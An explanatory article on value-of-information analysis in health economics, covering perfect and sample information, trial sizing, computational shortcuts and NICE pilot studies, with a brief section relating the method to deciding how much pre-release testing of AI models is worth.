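# Value-of-information analysis from health economics and the design of AI evaluations

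## What question does value-of-information analysis answer?

Value-of-information analysis (VOI) calculates how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learns more before making it. It applies when someone must choose between options with uncertain outcomes and could first pay for a trial, a survey or a test. The result is in the same unit as the outcomes, usually money or health, so the decision-maker can compare it directly with the cost of the study. The theory dates from around 1960. Health economists adopted it because health systems must repeatedly decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to pay for new treatments.

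Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. Before releasing a new model, a developer runs evaluations, sometimes with outside experts. These are sets of tasks and probing conversations meant to show what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it would give a novice useful help with making a weapon. The results inform the release decision: whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it or shelve it. More testing takes money and time, and at some point it is no longer worth doing. Health economists have a method for finding that point in medicine.

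### Paying to look first

Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with two closed bags in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, an introduction written for the health economics society ISPOR. One bag holds $100, the other holds nothing, and a player may take only one. Choosing blind is worth $50 on average, because the player wins half the time. A player who looks inside one bag first always leaves with the $100, so looking is worth paying up to $50 for. If the prize were $1,000, looking would be worth $500, because a wrong choice would cost more. With five bags and $100 in one of them, a blind choice is worth $20 on average, and knowing where the money is adds $80.

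Real studies seldom remove all doubt. Suppose the player may look into only three of the five bags. The player finds the money three times in five, and otherwise guesses between the two remaining bags and is right half the time. Average winnings are $80, which is $60 more than from choosing blind. If looking costs a flat $10 plus $5 a bag, the player pays $25 and is still $35 better off on average than if they had chosen blind.

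Looking has value in these games only because it can change which bag the player takes, so the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of resolving it. If one bag holds $100 in plain view and a closed bag holds an unknown sum below $90, looking inside the closed bag is worth nothing, because the player would take the $100 whatever it held. Fenwick and colleagues draw the same contrast between two medical technologies. The first has very uncertain costs and effects, but every plausible combination of them leads to the same decision. The second has a narrower range, but it includes both good and poor value, so only research on the second could be worthwhile.

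### Treatments, QALYs and net benefit

In medicine, treatments take the place of the bags. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of whether a health system should pay for a treatment, test or device. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this. Its appraisers compare care for different diseases, so they need a common measure of health, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, such as two years in a state that people rate as half as good as full health.

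When a health system with a fixed budget pays for a costlier treatment, it displaces other care, and the health that those other patients lose has to count against the treatment (Griffin, 2010, *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*). Because it is difficult to work out exactly which services would shrink, appraisers instead use a cost-effectiveness threshold, the amount a health system is prepared to pay for one more QALY. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gave the range that NICE then used as around £20,000 to £30,000.

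A threshold allows effects and costs to be combined into one number. An option's net benefit is the value of its effects minus its costs, with both measured in either money or health. If a new drug gives each patient 0.5 QALYs more than the old one and costs £8,000 more, then at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY the extra health is worth £10,000, and the drug's net benefit over the old one is £2,000 per patient. Equivalently, the £8,000 would have bought 0.4 QALYs elsewhere, so the net benefit is 0.1 QALYs per patient. But the 0.5 QALYs and the £8,000 are both estimates, and the true net benefit could well be negative.

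### Claxton's case against significance as a decision rule

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard showed how to value a study before collecting any data. They worked in the Bayesian tradition, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. The decision-maker starts with a prior, the probability distribution that describes his or her beliefs before the study. For each result the study might produce, the decision-maker works out how it would change those beliefs and which option would then look best, and then averages the gains over all the results. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. Fenwick and colleagues also trace value-of-information analysis to the economics of information, on which George Stigler published in 1961.

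Medicine began using VOI later, and an early application in 1981 addressed how large a study of electronic fetal monitoring should be. Fenwick and colleagues credit two papers, Karl Claxton's in 1999 and David Meltzer's in 2001, with making VOI a formal approach to setting priorities for health research.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, criticized how health economists then handled uncertainty. Much of their statistical work applied the ordinary tests of medical research to cost-effectiveness results. A test of statistical significance measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two treatments were equal. By convention, a difference is significant if that would happen less than one time in twenty. If decisions follow this convention, the old treatment stays in place until the new one passes the test.

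An invented example shows the problem with that. Suppose the evidence puts the net benefit of a new treatment at £600 per patient, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's imprecision) of £800. The conventional 95% interval runs from roughly minus £970 to plus £2,170, which includes zero, so the result is not significant and the old treatment stays. Yet if the decision-maker has no other information, there is about a 77% chance that the new treatment is better. Patients still need treatment in the meantime, so keeping the old one is also a choice. For 10,000 patients, that choice gives up an expected £6 million of net benefit, which the one-in-twenty convention doesn't take into account.

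Claxton therefore calls the rules of inference arbitrary and, for such decisions, irrelevant. The health system should adopt the option with the highest mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The same objection applies to a Bayesian variant, in which analysts treat any difference within a set band around zero as no difference. Claxton argues that choosing an option with a lower mean net benefit causes a loss that can be measured in resources or health forgone.

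In Claxton's scheme, the remaining 23% chance that the old treatment is better doesn't affect which treatment to adopt today, but it does affect whether to pay for more evidence. Claxton describes these two decisions as simultaneous but conceptually separate. To decide whether to pay for more evidence, the decision-maker needs to know both the probability of an error and how much patients would lose by it. A significance level doesn't measure that loss or the number of patients affected. An insignificant result may therefore call for no further study if the disease is rare or the treatments are nearly equal in value, while a significant one may still justify a large trial if a mistake is unlikely but would cause a large loss. VOI multiplies the probability of an error by the size of the loss, so that the funder can compare the product with the cost of the study.

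The rule assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, one who cares about the average result and not the spread around it. This is fairly easy to defend for a public body that makes many decisions on behalf of millions of people, since bad luck with one treatment will tend to offset good luck with another. Fenwick and colleagues adopt the assumption but acknowledge that some economists dispute it at the population level.

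### When adoption is hard to undo

A more damaging objection to going with the mean for now is that dropping a treatment when better evidence arrives can be expensive, since the health system may already have trained staff and bought equipment. Griffin adds the cost of publicizing the change and the credibility that a public body can lose by reversing itself.

Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example, using a method from finance. A hypothetical investment has an unrecoverable cost of £4,500. It will yield either £400 a year for ever, with a probability of 40%, or £200 a year for ever, with a probability of 60%. The expected yield is £280 a year, which is worth £5,600 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, so investing now has an expected net benefit of £1,100. Under Claxton's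 rule, this looks like a reason to invest.

Now suppose that the true yield will become known after a year. A decision-maker who waits will invest only if the news is good, and the investment will then be worth £3,333 in today's money. If the news is bad, the decision-maker does not invest and loses nothing. The chance of good news is 40 per cent, so waiting has an expected value of £1,333. This is £233 more than investing now, even though waiting gives up a year of benefits.

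Waiting is better only because the buyer cannot recover the £4,500 once it is spent. If the buyer could sell the equipment after a year for the full price, investing at once would be worth about £1,386, more than waiting. The strength of the objection therefore varies by case, and the purchase price is an unreliable guide to it. Palmer and Smith point out that costly machines may have a good resale market, while a cheap screening programme may be impossible to withdraw once the public expects it.

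Adopting a treatment can also prevent further research on it. According to Griffin, once a health system agrees to pay for a treatment, its manufacturer has little reason to fund another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to randomly assign patients to go without a treatment that is now recommended. Rejecting a treatment can prevent research too, for example into rare side effects that would show up only in wide use.

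In *Dangerous omissions*, Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2011) consider an appraisal body that can approve or refuse a treatment but cannot order research. Such a body has to weigh the benefit of immediate access for today's patients against the loss of evidence that would help future patients. Sometimes it should withhold general approval from a treatment it expects to be cost-effective, and fund it only for patients who take part in a study. They add that deciding on expected net benefit alone gives manufacturers no incentive to lower the price or provide better evidence.

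Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, turn this into a choice among four kinds of guidance: approve, approve while research continues, pay only within research, or reject. A treatment must be cost-effective on average to be approved, but that is no longer enough. Outright approval makes sense only at a lower price than the one at which the treatment is expected to be good value. If there is enough doubt about effectiveness or harm, even a free drug might not qualify for outright approval.

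The simple form of the 1999 rule, which compares only the mean net benefit of each treatment on present evidence, can give the wrong answer when adoption is costly to reverse or closes off research. The decision-maker still picks the option with the highest expected net benefit, but the options now include waiting and partial approval, and the calculation for each must include the cost of reversing it and the value of any evidence it would forgo. Uncertainty therefore affects the adoption decision through these possible losses, measured in pounds or QALYs, and the one-in-twenty convention for statistical significance plays no part.

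### The same choice in AI evaluation

A release decision has much the same structure. Restricted release resembles approval within research because a limited group of users gets the model while the developer keeps learning about it. Some releases are harder to reverse than any drug approval, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall the copies. The rule about information that cannot change a choice applies unchanged. If no result from another month of testing would lead the developer to delay or restrict the model, that month has no value for the release decision, even if it adds to scientific knowledge.

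People who plan evaluations already make the decision that VOI was designed to inform. They choose how many tasks to write, how many biologists or security specialists to hire and how many weeks to spend, usually without stating the result's value.

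## How are the value of perfect information and the value of a trial calculated?

Health economists express that value through four linked quantities. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines all four and explains how to compute them. It is the second report of the ISPOR task force that also produced the introduction by Fenwick and colleagues.

### Perfect information

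Suppose, using invented figures, that a health system must choose between an old treatment and a new one. Analysts have combined the evidence on costs and QALYs to estimate the new treatment's incremental net benefit, which is its net benefit minus that of the old treatment. Their prior for the average benefit per patient is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of £500 and a standard deviation of £1,000. The standard deviation measures their uncertainty about the average over all patients, and the variation between individual patients is much larger.

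Under this prior there is a 69% chance that the new treatment is better and a 31% chance that it is worse. With nothing more to go on, the health system should adopt it and can expect to gain £500 per patient. If someone could reveal the true figure first, the health system would keep the old treatment whenever the new one was worse. In those cases the new treatment is worse by £641 on average, so knowing the truth saves 0.3085 × £641, or about £198 per patient. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding. In general form:

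EVPI = E[ max_d NB(d, θ) ] − max_d E[ NB(d, θ) ]

Here d stands for the options, θ (theta) for all the uncertain inputs together, and NB(d, θ) for the net benefit of option d when the inputs have the values θ. E means the average over the prior, and max_d means the figure for the best option. The first term is the average net benefit when the decision-maker learns θ before choosing the best option. The second is the net benefit of the option with the best average, which the decision-maker would choose without learning θ. In the example, the terms are £698 and £500.

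With two options and a normal prior there is an exact solution. Write m for the mean incremental net benefit and s for its standard deviation. Then:

EVPI = s × f(m/s) − m × F(−m/s)

Here f(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and F(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. If m is negative, the formula uses its absolute value. With m = 500 and s = 1,000, f(0.5) is 0.3521 and F(−0.5) is 0.3085, so the EVPI is £352.1 − £154.3 = £197.8. The other per-patient values in the example come from the same formula with a smaller s.

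### From one patient to the population

Information from one study can serve every patient the decision affects, so analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients over the life of the decision. If 10,000 people a year need treatment and the choice will stand for five years, the EVPI is £197.8 × 50,000, or about £9.9 million.

Most analysts also discount, giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. Rothery and colleagues replace the plain headcount with a discounted one:

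N = Σ Iₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Iₜ is the number of new patients in year t, r is the yearly discount rate, and the sum (Σ) runs from year 0 to the last year in which the information is useful. At 3.5% a year, the 50,000 patients count as about 46,700 and the EVPI falls to £9.2 million. The figures below are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

The population EVPI is the upper limit on what a study can be worth for this decision, so a study that costs more than £9.9 million can't be worth its price. A cheaper study may or may not be worth its price, because a real study doesn't provide perfect information.

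The number of years is the least certain part of the calculation. Information loses its value when a better treatment arrives, a patent expires and prices drop, or someone else's study answers the question. Rothery and colleagues say the effect of these changes can't be quantified with certainty, although past experience and known upcoming products give some guidance. In the example, each year added to or removed from the horizon changes the EVPI by about £2 million.

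The EVPI also depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, and tends to be largest near the threshold where the options look equally good. In an illustration by Rothery and colleagues, the population EVPI exceeds the cost of research only at thresholds between $19,000 and $38,000 per QALY. They therefore advise analysts to report results for several thresholds, or as a curve.

### Which uncertainty matters

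Studies usually address some of the inputs and leave the rest alone. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty about one input or group of inputs. Call the inputs of interest φ (phi):

EVPPI = E[ max_d E[ NB(d, θ) | φ ] ] − max_d E[ NB(d, θ) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The inner average is over the inputs that remain uncertain once φ is known. The decision-maker picks the best option based on that average, and the outer average is over the possible values of φ.

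Suppose the uncertainty in the example has two independent sources, the treatment's effect on health and its cost. The effect contributes a standard deviation of £900 and the cost contributes £436. (The variances of independent sources add, and 900² + 436² is about 1,000².) Someone who learned the true effect would still have to use the average cost, so the expected net benefit would vary with a standard deviation of £900. Putting s = 900 into the formula gives an EVPPI of £163 per patient for the effect, and s = 436 gives £27 for the cost.

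These add up to £190, which is £8 less than the EVPI, because learning both the effect and the cost can change the decision when learning either alone would not. The health system will change its decision only if new information lowers the estimate by more than £500. Bad news about the effect might lower it by £300 and bad news about the cost by another £300, for a total of £600.

The EVPPIs can also add up to more than the EVPI. If the prior mean were zero, with the same standard deviations, the EVPPIs would be £359 and £174, which sum to £533, while the EVPI would be £399. When the two treatments have the same expected value, learning about either input is enough to favour one treatment, so the two pieces of information partly duplicate each other. To value a study that informs several inputs, an analyst therefore has to calculate the EVPPI for the whole group.

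Since no study can reveal an input exactly, the EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of any study of that input. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo* (2017) recommends using this limit to discard unpromising trials before designing them. In its example, the limit for 50,000 patients is £8.2 million for research on the effect and £1.4 million for research on cost. A £2 million study of cost would therefore not be worthwhile, whatever its design.

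Different inputs also call for different kinds of study. In *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014) modelled the use of intravenous fluids for African children with severe malaria. Learning how fluids affect mortality would take a randomized trial, but learning how often neurological damage persists would take only a cohort study that follows survivors for six months. Comparing the EVPPIs of these groups of inputs helps a funder decide which kind of study to consider.

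### What a particular trial is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from one particular study of a stated design and size. Write X for the data the study will produce:

EVSI = E[ max_d E[ NB(d, θ) | X ] ] − max_d E[ NB(d, θ) ]

The value of a trial has the same form as the EVPPI, but with imperfect data in place of exact knowledge. Nobody has seen the data yet, so the outer average covers every result the study might produce, each weighted by its probability under the prior.

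If a trial records costs and health for 200 patients in each arm, and net benefit varies between patients with a standard deviation of £10,000, the standard error of the difference between the arms is £10,000 × √(2/200), or £1,000. This equals the prior's standard deviation, so the decision-maker should give the prior and the trial equal weight, which puts the updated estimate halfway between the prior mean of £500 and the trial result. If the trial finds the new treatment £300 worse, the updated estimate is still plus £100, and the health system should carry on using it. Only a result worse than minus £500 would reverse the decision, and the chance of such a result is about 24%.

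To calculate the EVSI, the analyst needs to know how far the updated estimate is likely to move. *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2024) derives this for normal distributions. It treats the prior as though it came from an earlier study, whose size is called the prior effective sample size, n₀. After a new study of size n, the updated mean gives the new data a weight of v = n/(n + n₀) and the prior a weight of 1 − v. Before the study is run, the updated mean has an expected value equal to the prior mean and a standard deviation equal to the prior's multiplied by √v.

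In the example, n₀ is 200 patients per arm, because a trial of that size would be as precise as the prior. A new trial with 200 per arm therefore gives v = ½, and the updated mean has a standard deviation of £1,000 × √½, or £707. With s = 707, the EVSI is £219.7 − £119.9, or about £100 per patient. For 50,000 patients, that is £5.0 million, about half the value of perfect information.

### Subtracting the cost and choosing a size

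The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI over everyone the decision affects, minus the full cost of the study:

ENBS = N × EVSI − C

N is the number of patients who benefit, discounted if necessary, and C is the cost. If the trial costs £2 million, its ENBS is about £3 million, or £2.7 million with discounting at 3.5%. Rothery and colleagues include what patients lose while the research runs in the cost. Here, 200 people in the trial receive the old treatment, at an expected loss of £500 each, or £100,000 in total. The £2 million is meant to include this loss.

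The calculation so far assumes that the results are available immediately. If they arrive after two of the five years, only the remaining 30,000 patients can benefit, so the EVSI drops to £3.0 million and the ENBS to about £1 million, or £0.7 million with discounting. These figures assume that patients get the new treatment in the meantime and that the health system can drop it later at no cost.

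If the health system had to withhold the new treatment until the trial ended, 20,000 patients would each forgo an expected £500. The total loss of £10 million would far exceed the £3 million that the results are worth. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (Vervaart, Strong and colleagues, 2021) considers this trade-off for drugs that are appraised while their trials are still running, often when few patients have died or relapsed. The value of waiting is the EVSI of the extra follow-up, calculated from a prior that already includes the trial's early results.

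An analyst can also use the ENBS to choose the size of a trial. Suppose the £2 million consists of £1 million in fixed costs and £2,500 for each of the 400 patients. The analyst can then repeat the calculation for other sizes.

| Patients per arm | EVSI per patient | EVSI for 50,000 patients | Cost of trial | ENBS | ENBS if results take two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £30 | £1.48m | £1.25m | £0.23m | −£0.36m |
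| 100 | £62 | £3.08m | £1.50m | £1.58m | £0.35m |
| 200 | £100 | £4.99m | £2.00m | £2.99m | £0.99m |
| 300 | £121 | £6.06m | £2.50m | £3.56m | £1.14m |
| 400 | £135 | £6.75m | £3.00m | £3.75m | £1.05m |
| 500 | £145 | £7.23m | £3.50m | £3.73m | £0.84m |

Each extra patient adds less information than the one before but costs the same. Going from 400 to 500 patients per arm adds £0.48 million of value for £0.5 million of cost, so 500 is slightly too many. The ENBS peaks at about 430 per arm, although anything between 350 and 500 does nearly as well. If the results take two years, fewer patients benefit from them and the best size falls to about 300 per arm.

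Trialists normally choose a trial's size with a power calculation, which finds the number of patients needed for a good chance of a statistically significant result if the treatment has a specified effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of £500, the trial would need about 6,300 patients per arm. At the same prices, it would cost more than £32 million, over three times the value of perfect information. The gap would often be smaller, because trialists usually work from a clinical outcome that varies less between patients than net benefit does. Even so, a power calculation does not include the number of future patients or the price of the trial. According to *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, researchers have typically used VOI to supplement the standard calculation rather than replace it.

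### Probabilistic analysis

The exact formula works because the example has one normally distributed number. A real appraisal uses a decision model in which net benefit depends on many inputs. *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2016) gives a deliberately simple example of a preventive treatment for a mild infection. The inputs are the risk of infection, the number of days an infection lasts, the cost of each day's care, the cost of the new treatment and the factor by which the treatment reduces the risk. Even in this case, net benefit involves products of four of these inputs. Full models follow patients through states such as remission, relapse and death, and some simulate patients one by one.

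In probabilistic analysis, analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a value from each, run the model and record the net benefit of every option. They repeat this thousands of times. Inputs that tend to rise and fall together need a joint distribution. Running the model once, with every input at its average, can give the wrong expected net benefit when the model is non-linear.

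Calculating the EVPI from these runs takes little extra computation. Suppose that five runs gave incremental net benefits of £1,400, −£700, £900, £200 and £700. Their mean is £500, so the new treatment looks better. Someone with perfect information would have refused the treatment in the second run, getting £0 instead of −£700. That raises the average to £640, so the EVPI on these five runs is the difference, £140. With 10,000 draws from the example's prior, the estimate would be close to £198.

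### Nested simulation and its cost

The EVPPI and EVSI are harder to calculate because each has an average inside another average. The direct approach is nested Monte Carlo, a simulation inside a simulation. To value a trial, the analyst draws a possible truth from the prior, simulates the data the trial would then produce, and updates the prior with those data. The analyst then draws many sets of inputs from the updated distribution and runs the model on each to find which option looks best. Each pass covers one possible trial result, so the analyst has to repeat the procedure thousands of times.

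Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio cite advice to use around 10,000 draws at each level, which means 100 million runs of the model. That takes about twelve days if each run takes a hundredth of a second, and more than three years if each takes one second. Strong, Brennan and Oakley wrote in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* (2013) that such difficulties had limited EVSI to a small number of published examples.

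Running fewer inner simulations saves time but makes information look too valuable, as Madan and colleagues warn. Averages from a few runs are noisy, and picking the option with the highest average favours those overestimated by chance. Suppose an input in the treatment example has no effect on net benefit, so its true EVPPI is zero. With only ten inner draws, the estimate would be about £8 per patient, or £380,000 for the population. With a hundred, the error would be almost zero.

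Madan and colleagues set out the conditions under which an analyst can skip the inner simulation and run a single loop using the averages of the remaining inputs. In the infection model, net benefit is linear in each of the two costs. If the costs are independent of the medical inputs, the analyst can calculate the EVPPI of the medical inputs with the costs set to their averages. Rothery and colleagues prefer this method where it is valid, but ask analysts to check that the conditions hold.

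### Regression

Strong, Brennan and Oakley's method works for models of any complexity and uses only the runs from the probabilistic analysis. For each run, the analyst treats the inputs as true, simulates one dataset from the proposed trial and reduces it to the summary that the trial would report, such as the difference in means. The analyst then fits a curve that predicts net benefit from that summary. The curve's value at a given result estimates the net benefit that a decision-maker would expect after seeing that result, so the curve replaces the inner simulation.

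The treatment example shows why. The analyst draws 10,000 possible true values from the prior and simulates one trial result for each. When the true values are plotted against the results, the points scatter widely, but the best-fitting line is £250 plus half the result, the same halfway rule that Bayesian updating gave above. For each simulated trial, the analyst takes the larger of zero and the line's height, then averages these values and subtracts the £500 available without a trial, which again gives about £100.

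Strong, Oakley and colleagues present the method in full in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information Using the Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis Sample*. It assumes that a few summary numbers capture the information in the trial's results and that expected net benefit changes smoothly with those numbers. Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* that fitting the curve well becomes difficult when a study has more than five or six outcomes. Analysts can check the fit by plotting the curve's errors, which should show no pattern. The same method gives the EVPPI if they fit the curve to the inputs of interest instead of the trial summary.

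The gain in speed makes it practical to compare many designs. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* calculated the value of 24 trial designs for an online programme that helps people keep weight off. The model simulated individual patients and was so slow that only 3,000 runs were feasible, but regression on those runs was enough to calculate the value of all 24 designs.

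### Three other shortcuts

The Gaussian approximation extends the normal-distribution arithmetic of the treatment example to larger models. The analyst fits a curve that predicts net benefit from the inputs, shrinks the simulated inputs towards their averages by the factor √v, and uses the curve to predict net benefit from the shrunken inputs. Once the prior effective sample size is known, trying another trial size takes almost no extra work. The method assumes that inputs and data are roughly normally distributed. Kunst and colleagues warn that it can be inaccurate when the prior effective sample size is small. Li and colleagues show that it can also be biased when net benefit is strongly non-linear in the inputs, and they add a correction for the curvature.

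Moment matching starts from the simulations used to calculate the EVPPI. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) states the assumption that a real study would produce a distribution of expected net benefits similar to the one produced by perfect information about the same inputs, but narrower. The analyst therefore shrinks the perfect-information distribution to the right width. Finding that width still takes nested simulation, but for 30 to 50 possible datasets instead of thousands. Unlike the other shortcuts, moment matching requires analysts to run the model again. Kunst and colleagues advise against relying on it for studies with fewer than ten participants, and say it works best when the EVPPI of the inputs under study is more than 40% of the EVPI.

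Importance sampling reweights the existing simulations. For each simulated dataset, the analyst calculates the probability of those data under every set of inputs in the probabilistic analysis, then averages the net benefits, weighting each set by that probability. The method handles any number of outcomes but needs an explicit formula for the probability of the data. In a large study, the probability of any exact dataset is so close to zero that the computation can break down.

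Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, tested regression and these three alternatives on three published health models. One concerned a chemotherapy trial with six outcomes, another a chronic pain study with missing data, and the last relied mainly on observational evidence. All four methods produced estimates similar to those from nested simulation, but in minutes or hours rather than weeks. The inventors of several of the methods took part in the tests, so the comparison had expert users who knew how to avoid the pitfalls. Less specialized analysts can now use the free R package *voi*, which, as described on RDocumentation, covers regression, moment matching and importance sampling, and includes a simple calculation of the ENBS.

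Mathematicians have also reduced the computing that nested simulation needs. Giles and Goda (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, combine many rough inner simulations with progressively fewer, more accurate ones that correct them. Halving the error then takes about four times as much computing, the same rate as for an ordinary average. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) applies the same approach to EVSI. Researchers have since sought further reductions. *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (2025) uses the smoothness of the functions and includes a health EVPPI problem among its tests. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, compare three ways of choosing which study results to simulate, with engineering examples such as metal fatigue and unstable slopes. They find that the best choice depends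 strongly on the problem.

### Studies that go imperfectly

All these methods estimate the value of the study as simulated, so the EVSI is too high if the simulation assumes a flawless trial but real patients drop out or the measurements are biased. Rothery and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the expected flaws and analysing the simulated data the way the researchers would analyse the real data. In the treatment example, if half the patients in each arm dropped out purely by chance, 100 per arm would remain and the EVSI would fall from £100 to £62 per patient.

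People seldom drop out of trials purely by chance. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, simulated trials in which half the outcomes were missing, more often for older and sicker patients. They used imputation, which predicts missing outcomes from what the researchers know about each patient. To match the value of a complete trial with 100 patients, they needed about 210, and to match a complete chemotherapy trial with 1,000 patients, they needed about 2,450. The usual rule of doubling the number of patients when half the data will be missing would have given 200 and 2,000.

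*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026), by the same three authors, covers studies in which doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the treatment groups may also differ in age or health. After statistical adjustment for these differences, about 180 patients in an observational study were worth as much as 100 in a randomized trial, and about 2,250 as much as 1,000.

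The adjustment could work in these simulations because age drove the choice of treatment and the researchers had recorded everyone's age. Extra patients make up for lost precision, but if the researchers had not recorded whatever drove the choice, a larger study would have given a more precise estimate that was still biased. Imputation has a similar limit in the missing-data paper. It leaves a bias when patients' chance of dropping out depends on the missing outcome itself, and in both of the paper's examples the EVSI was even lower in this case.

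Building a full model takes time that many research funders don't have. Rothery and colleagues describe a quicker option, minimal modelling, which takes the uncertainty about net benefit directly from a clinical study, much as the treatment example does. It suits studies that captured every important difference between the options and ran long enough for those differences to appear. However, a minimal model can't be used to calculate the EVPPI of an input it doesn't contain. Funders can also leave out money and calculate the value of a trial in a single health outcome, such as deaths avoided. This is easier to calculate, but the result is harder to compare with the value of research on a disease that disables people without killing them.

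## How far do NICE and research funders use these calculations?

In Claxton's scheme, one decision-maker decides both whether to adopt a treatment and whether to pay for more evidence about it. In England, different bodies make these decisions. NICE appraises treatments, and when it recommends one, the National Health Service (NHS) must normally fund it within three months. NICE can also recommend research but has no budget to fund it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funds trials through its Health Technology Assessment programme, and manufacturers fund trials of their own products.

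Between 2002 and 2005, health economists tried out VOI with both NICE and the research programme. They showed that analysts could produce useful figures within weeks, but neither body adopted the calculations as routine.

### A pilot for the research programme

*A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) describes the first trial run. The programme's advisory panels normally worked from a vignette, a short summary of a clinical problem and the existing evidence. For four questions, the researchers added a decision model and calculated the EVPI. The questions concerned chest physiotherapy for asthma, chest physiotherapy for chronic lung disease, screening for an eye disease, and long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections.

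The antibiotics study gives the clearest picture of what a funder gains from such an analysis. Urinary infections can reach the kidneys and scar them, and scarred kidneys sometimes fail years later. Doctors can treat each infection as it comes or give a child antibiotics for up to three years to prevent more. The study compared treatment as needed with three preventive drugs: trimethoprim, nitrofurantoin and cotrimoxazole. In its model, preventing urinary infections also prevents some kidney infections, and so reduces scarring and kidney failure. The evidence on how well the drugs prevent infections came from four trials, all of poor quality, and the evidence for the later steps came from observational records.

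For three-year-old girls with normal urinary tracts, all three preventive drugs were cheaper and more effective than treating each infection. The choice between the drugs was much closer. Cotrimoxazole cost £77 more per child than trimethoprim and gained an extra 0.0046 QALYs. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, that gain is worth £138, which put cotrimoxazole ahead by £61, but it had only a 46% chance of being the best choice, against 45% for trimethoprim.

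The researchers repeated the analysis for boys, for one-year-olds, and for children with mild reflux, in which urine flows back towards the kidneys.

| Group | Chance that the preferred drug is best | EVPI over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 3, no reflux | 46% | £2.24m |
| Girls aged 3, reflux | 58% | £0.61m |
| Girls aged 1, no reflux | 50% | £0.69m |
| Girls aged 1, reflux | 73% | £0.54m |
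| Boys aged 3, no reflux | 77% | £0.04m |
| Boys aged 3, reflux | 30% | £0.02m |
| Boys aged 1, both groups | 45% and 72% | £0.44m |

The choice was least certain for three-year-old boys with reflux, but their EVPI was the smallest, at about £23,000, because there are so few of them that a wrong choice costs the health system little in total. The EVPI for three-year-old girls without reflux was a hundred times larger. It ranged from £1.28 million if the choice of drug would matter for five years to £2.95 million if it would matter for fifteen.

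The EVPPI then showed what kind of study to consider. For the girls without reflux, nearly all the value lay in learning how well the drugs prevent infections. Information on their effects in the first six months, which the existing trials covered, was worth up to £0.6 million, and information on their effects from six months to three years was worth up to £1.77 million. Better information on kidney failure was worth only £8,500. The researchers concluded that any new trial should compare cotrimoxazole with trimethoprim, and perhaps with nitrofurantoin, and should follow the children for longer than six months.

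The model omits antibiotic resistance, an obvious worry with a three-year course, because the researchers had no suitable evidence on it. The £2.24 million is therefore the maximum value only of research into the inputs in the model, and a study of resistance could be worth more.

### What the panels made of it

Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over ten to twelve weeks, and all were ready in time for the programme's meetings. The programme produced 45 vignettes a year, so modelling every topic would have required about 270 weeks of work a year, or five or six full-time analysts. Claxton and colleagues doubted that Britain had enough trained people and suggested modelling only some of the topics.

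Members of two panels scored the physiotherapy and eye-disease analyses from 1 to 5. On the panel for diagnostics and screening, six of the ten members gave the lowest mark for how much the model had contributed to their decision, and nobody gave more than 3. The eleven members of the other panel were more divided. Four members of each panel gave a 4 or a 5 for how helpful such modelling could be in future. Many members had found the models hard to follow.

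The programme's senior lecturers, who presented the method to the panels, were also unsure, and asked whether the money would be better spent on fuller vignettes for more topics. They reported that the eye-disease analysis had contributed to a change in the diagnostic panel's decision, but thought that the careful re-examination of the question, rather than the calculation, might have been responsible. This is weak evidence that VOI changed a funding decision, but if the lecturers were right, having to define the decision precisely was useful in itself.

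### A pilot for NICE

Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, examined six topics from NICE's work. NICE's committees were already recommending research, generally without formally analysing what it would be worth. The EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for a new way of preparing cervical screening samples to £865 million for drugs to prevent further blood clots in stroke patients. On these figures, more research on the cervical test was not a priority, while a trial in stroke patients could have been worth a great deal. The researchers completed the core work within four weeks, largely because most of the topics already had a suitable model.

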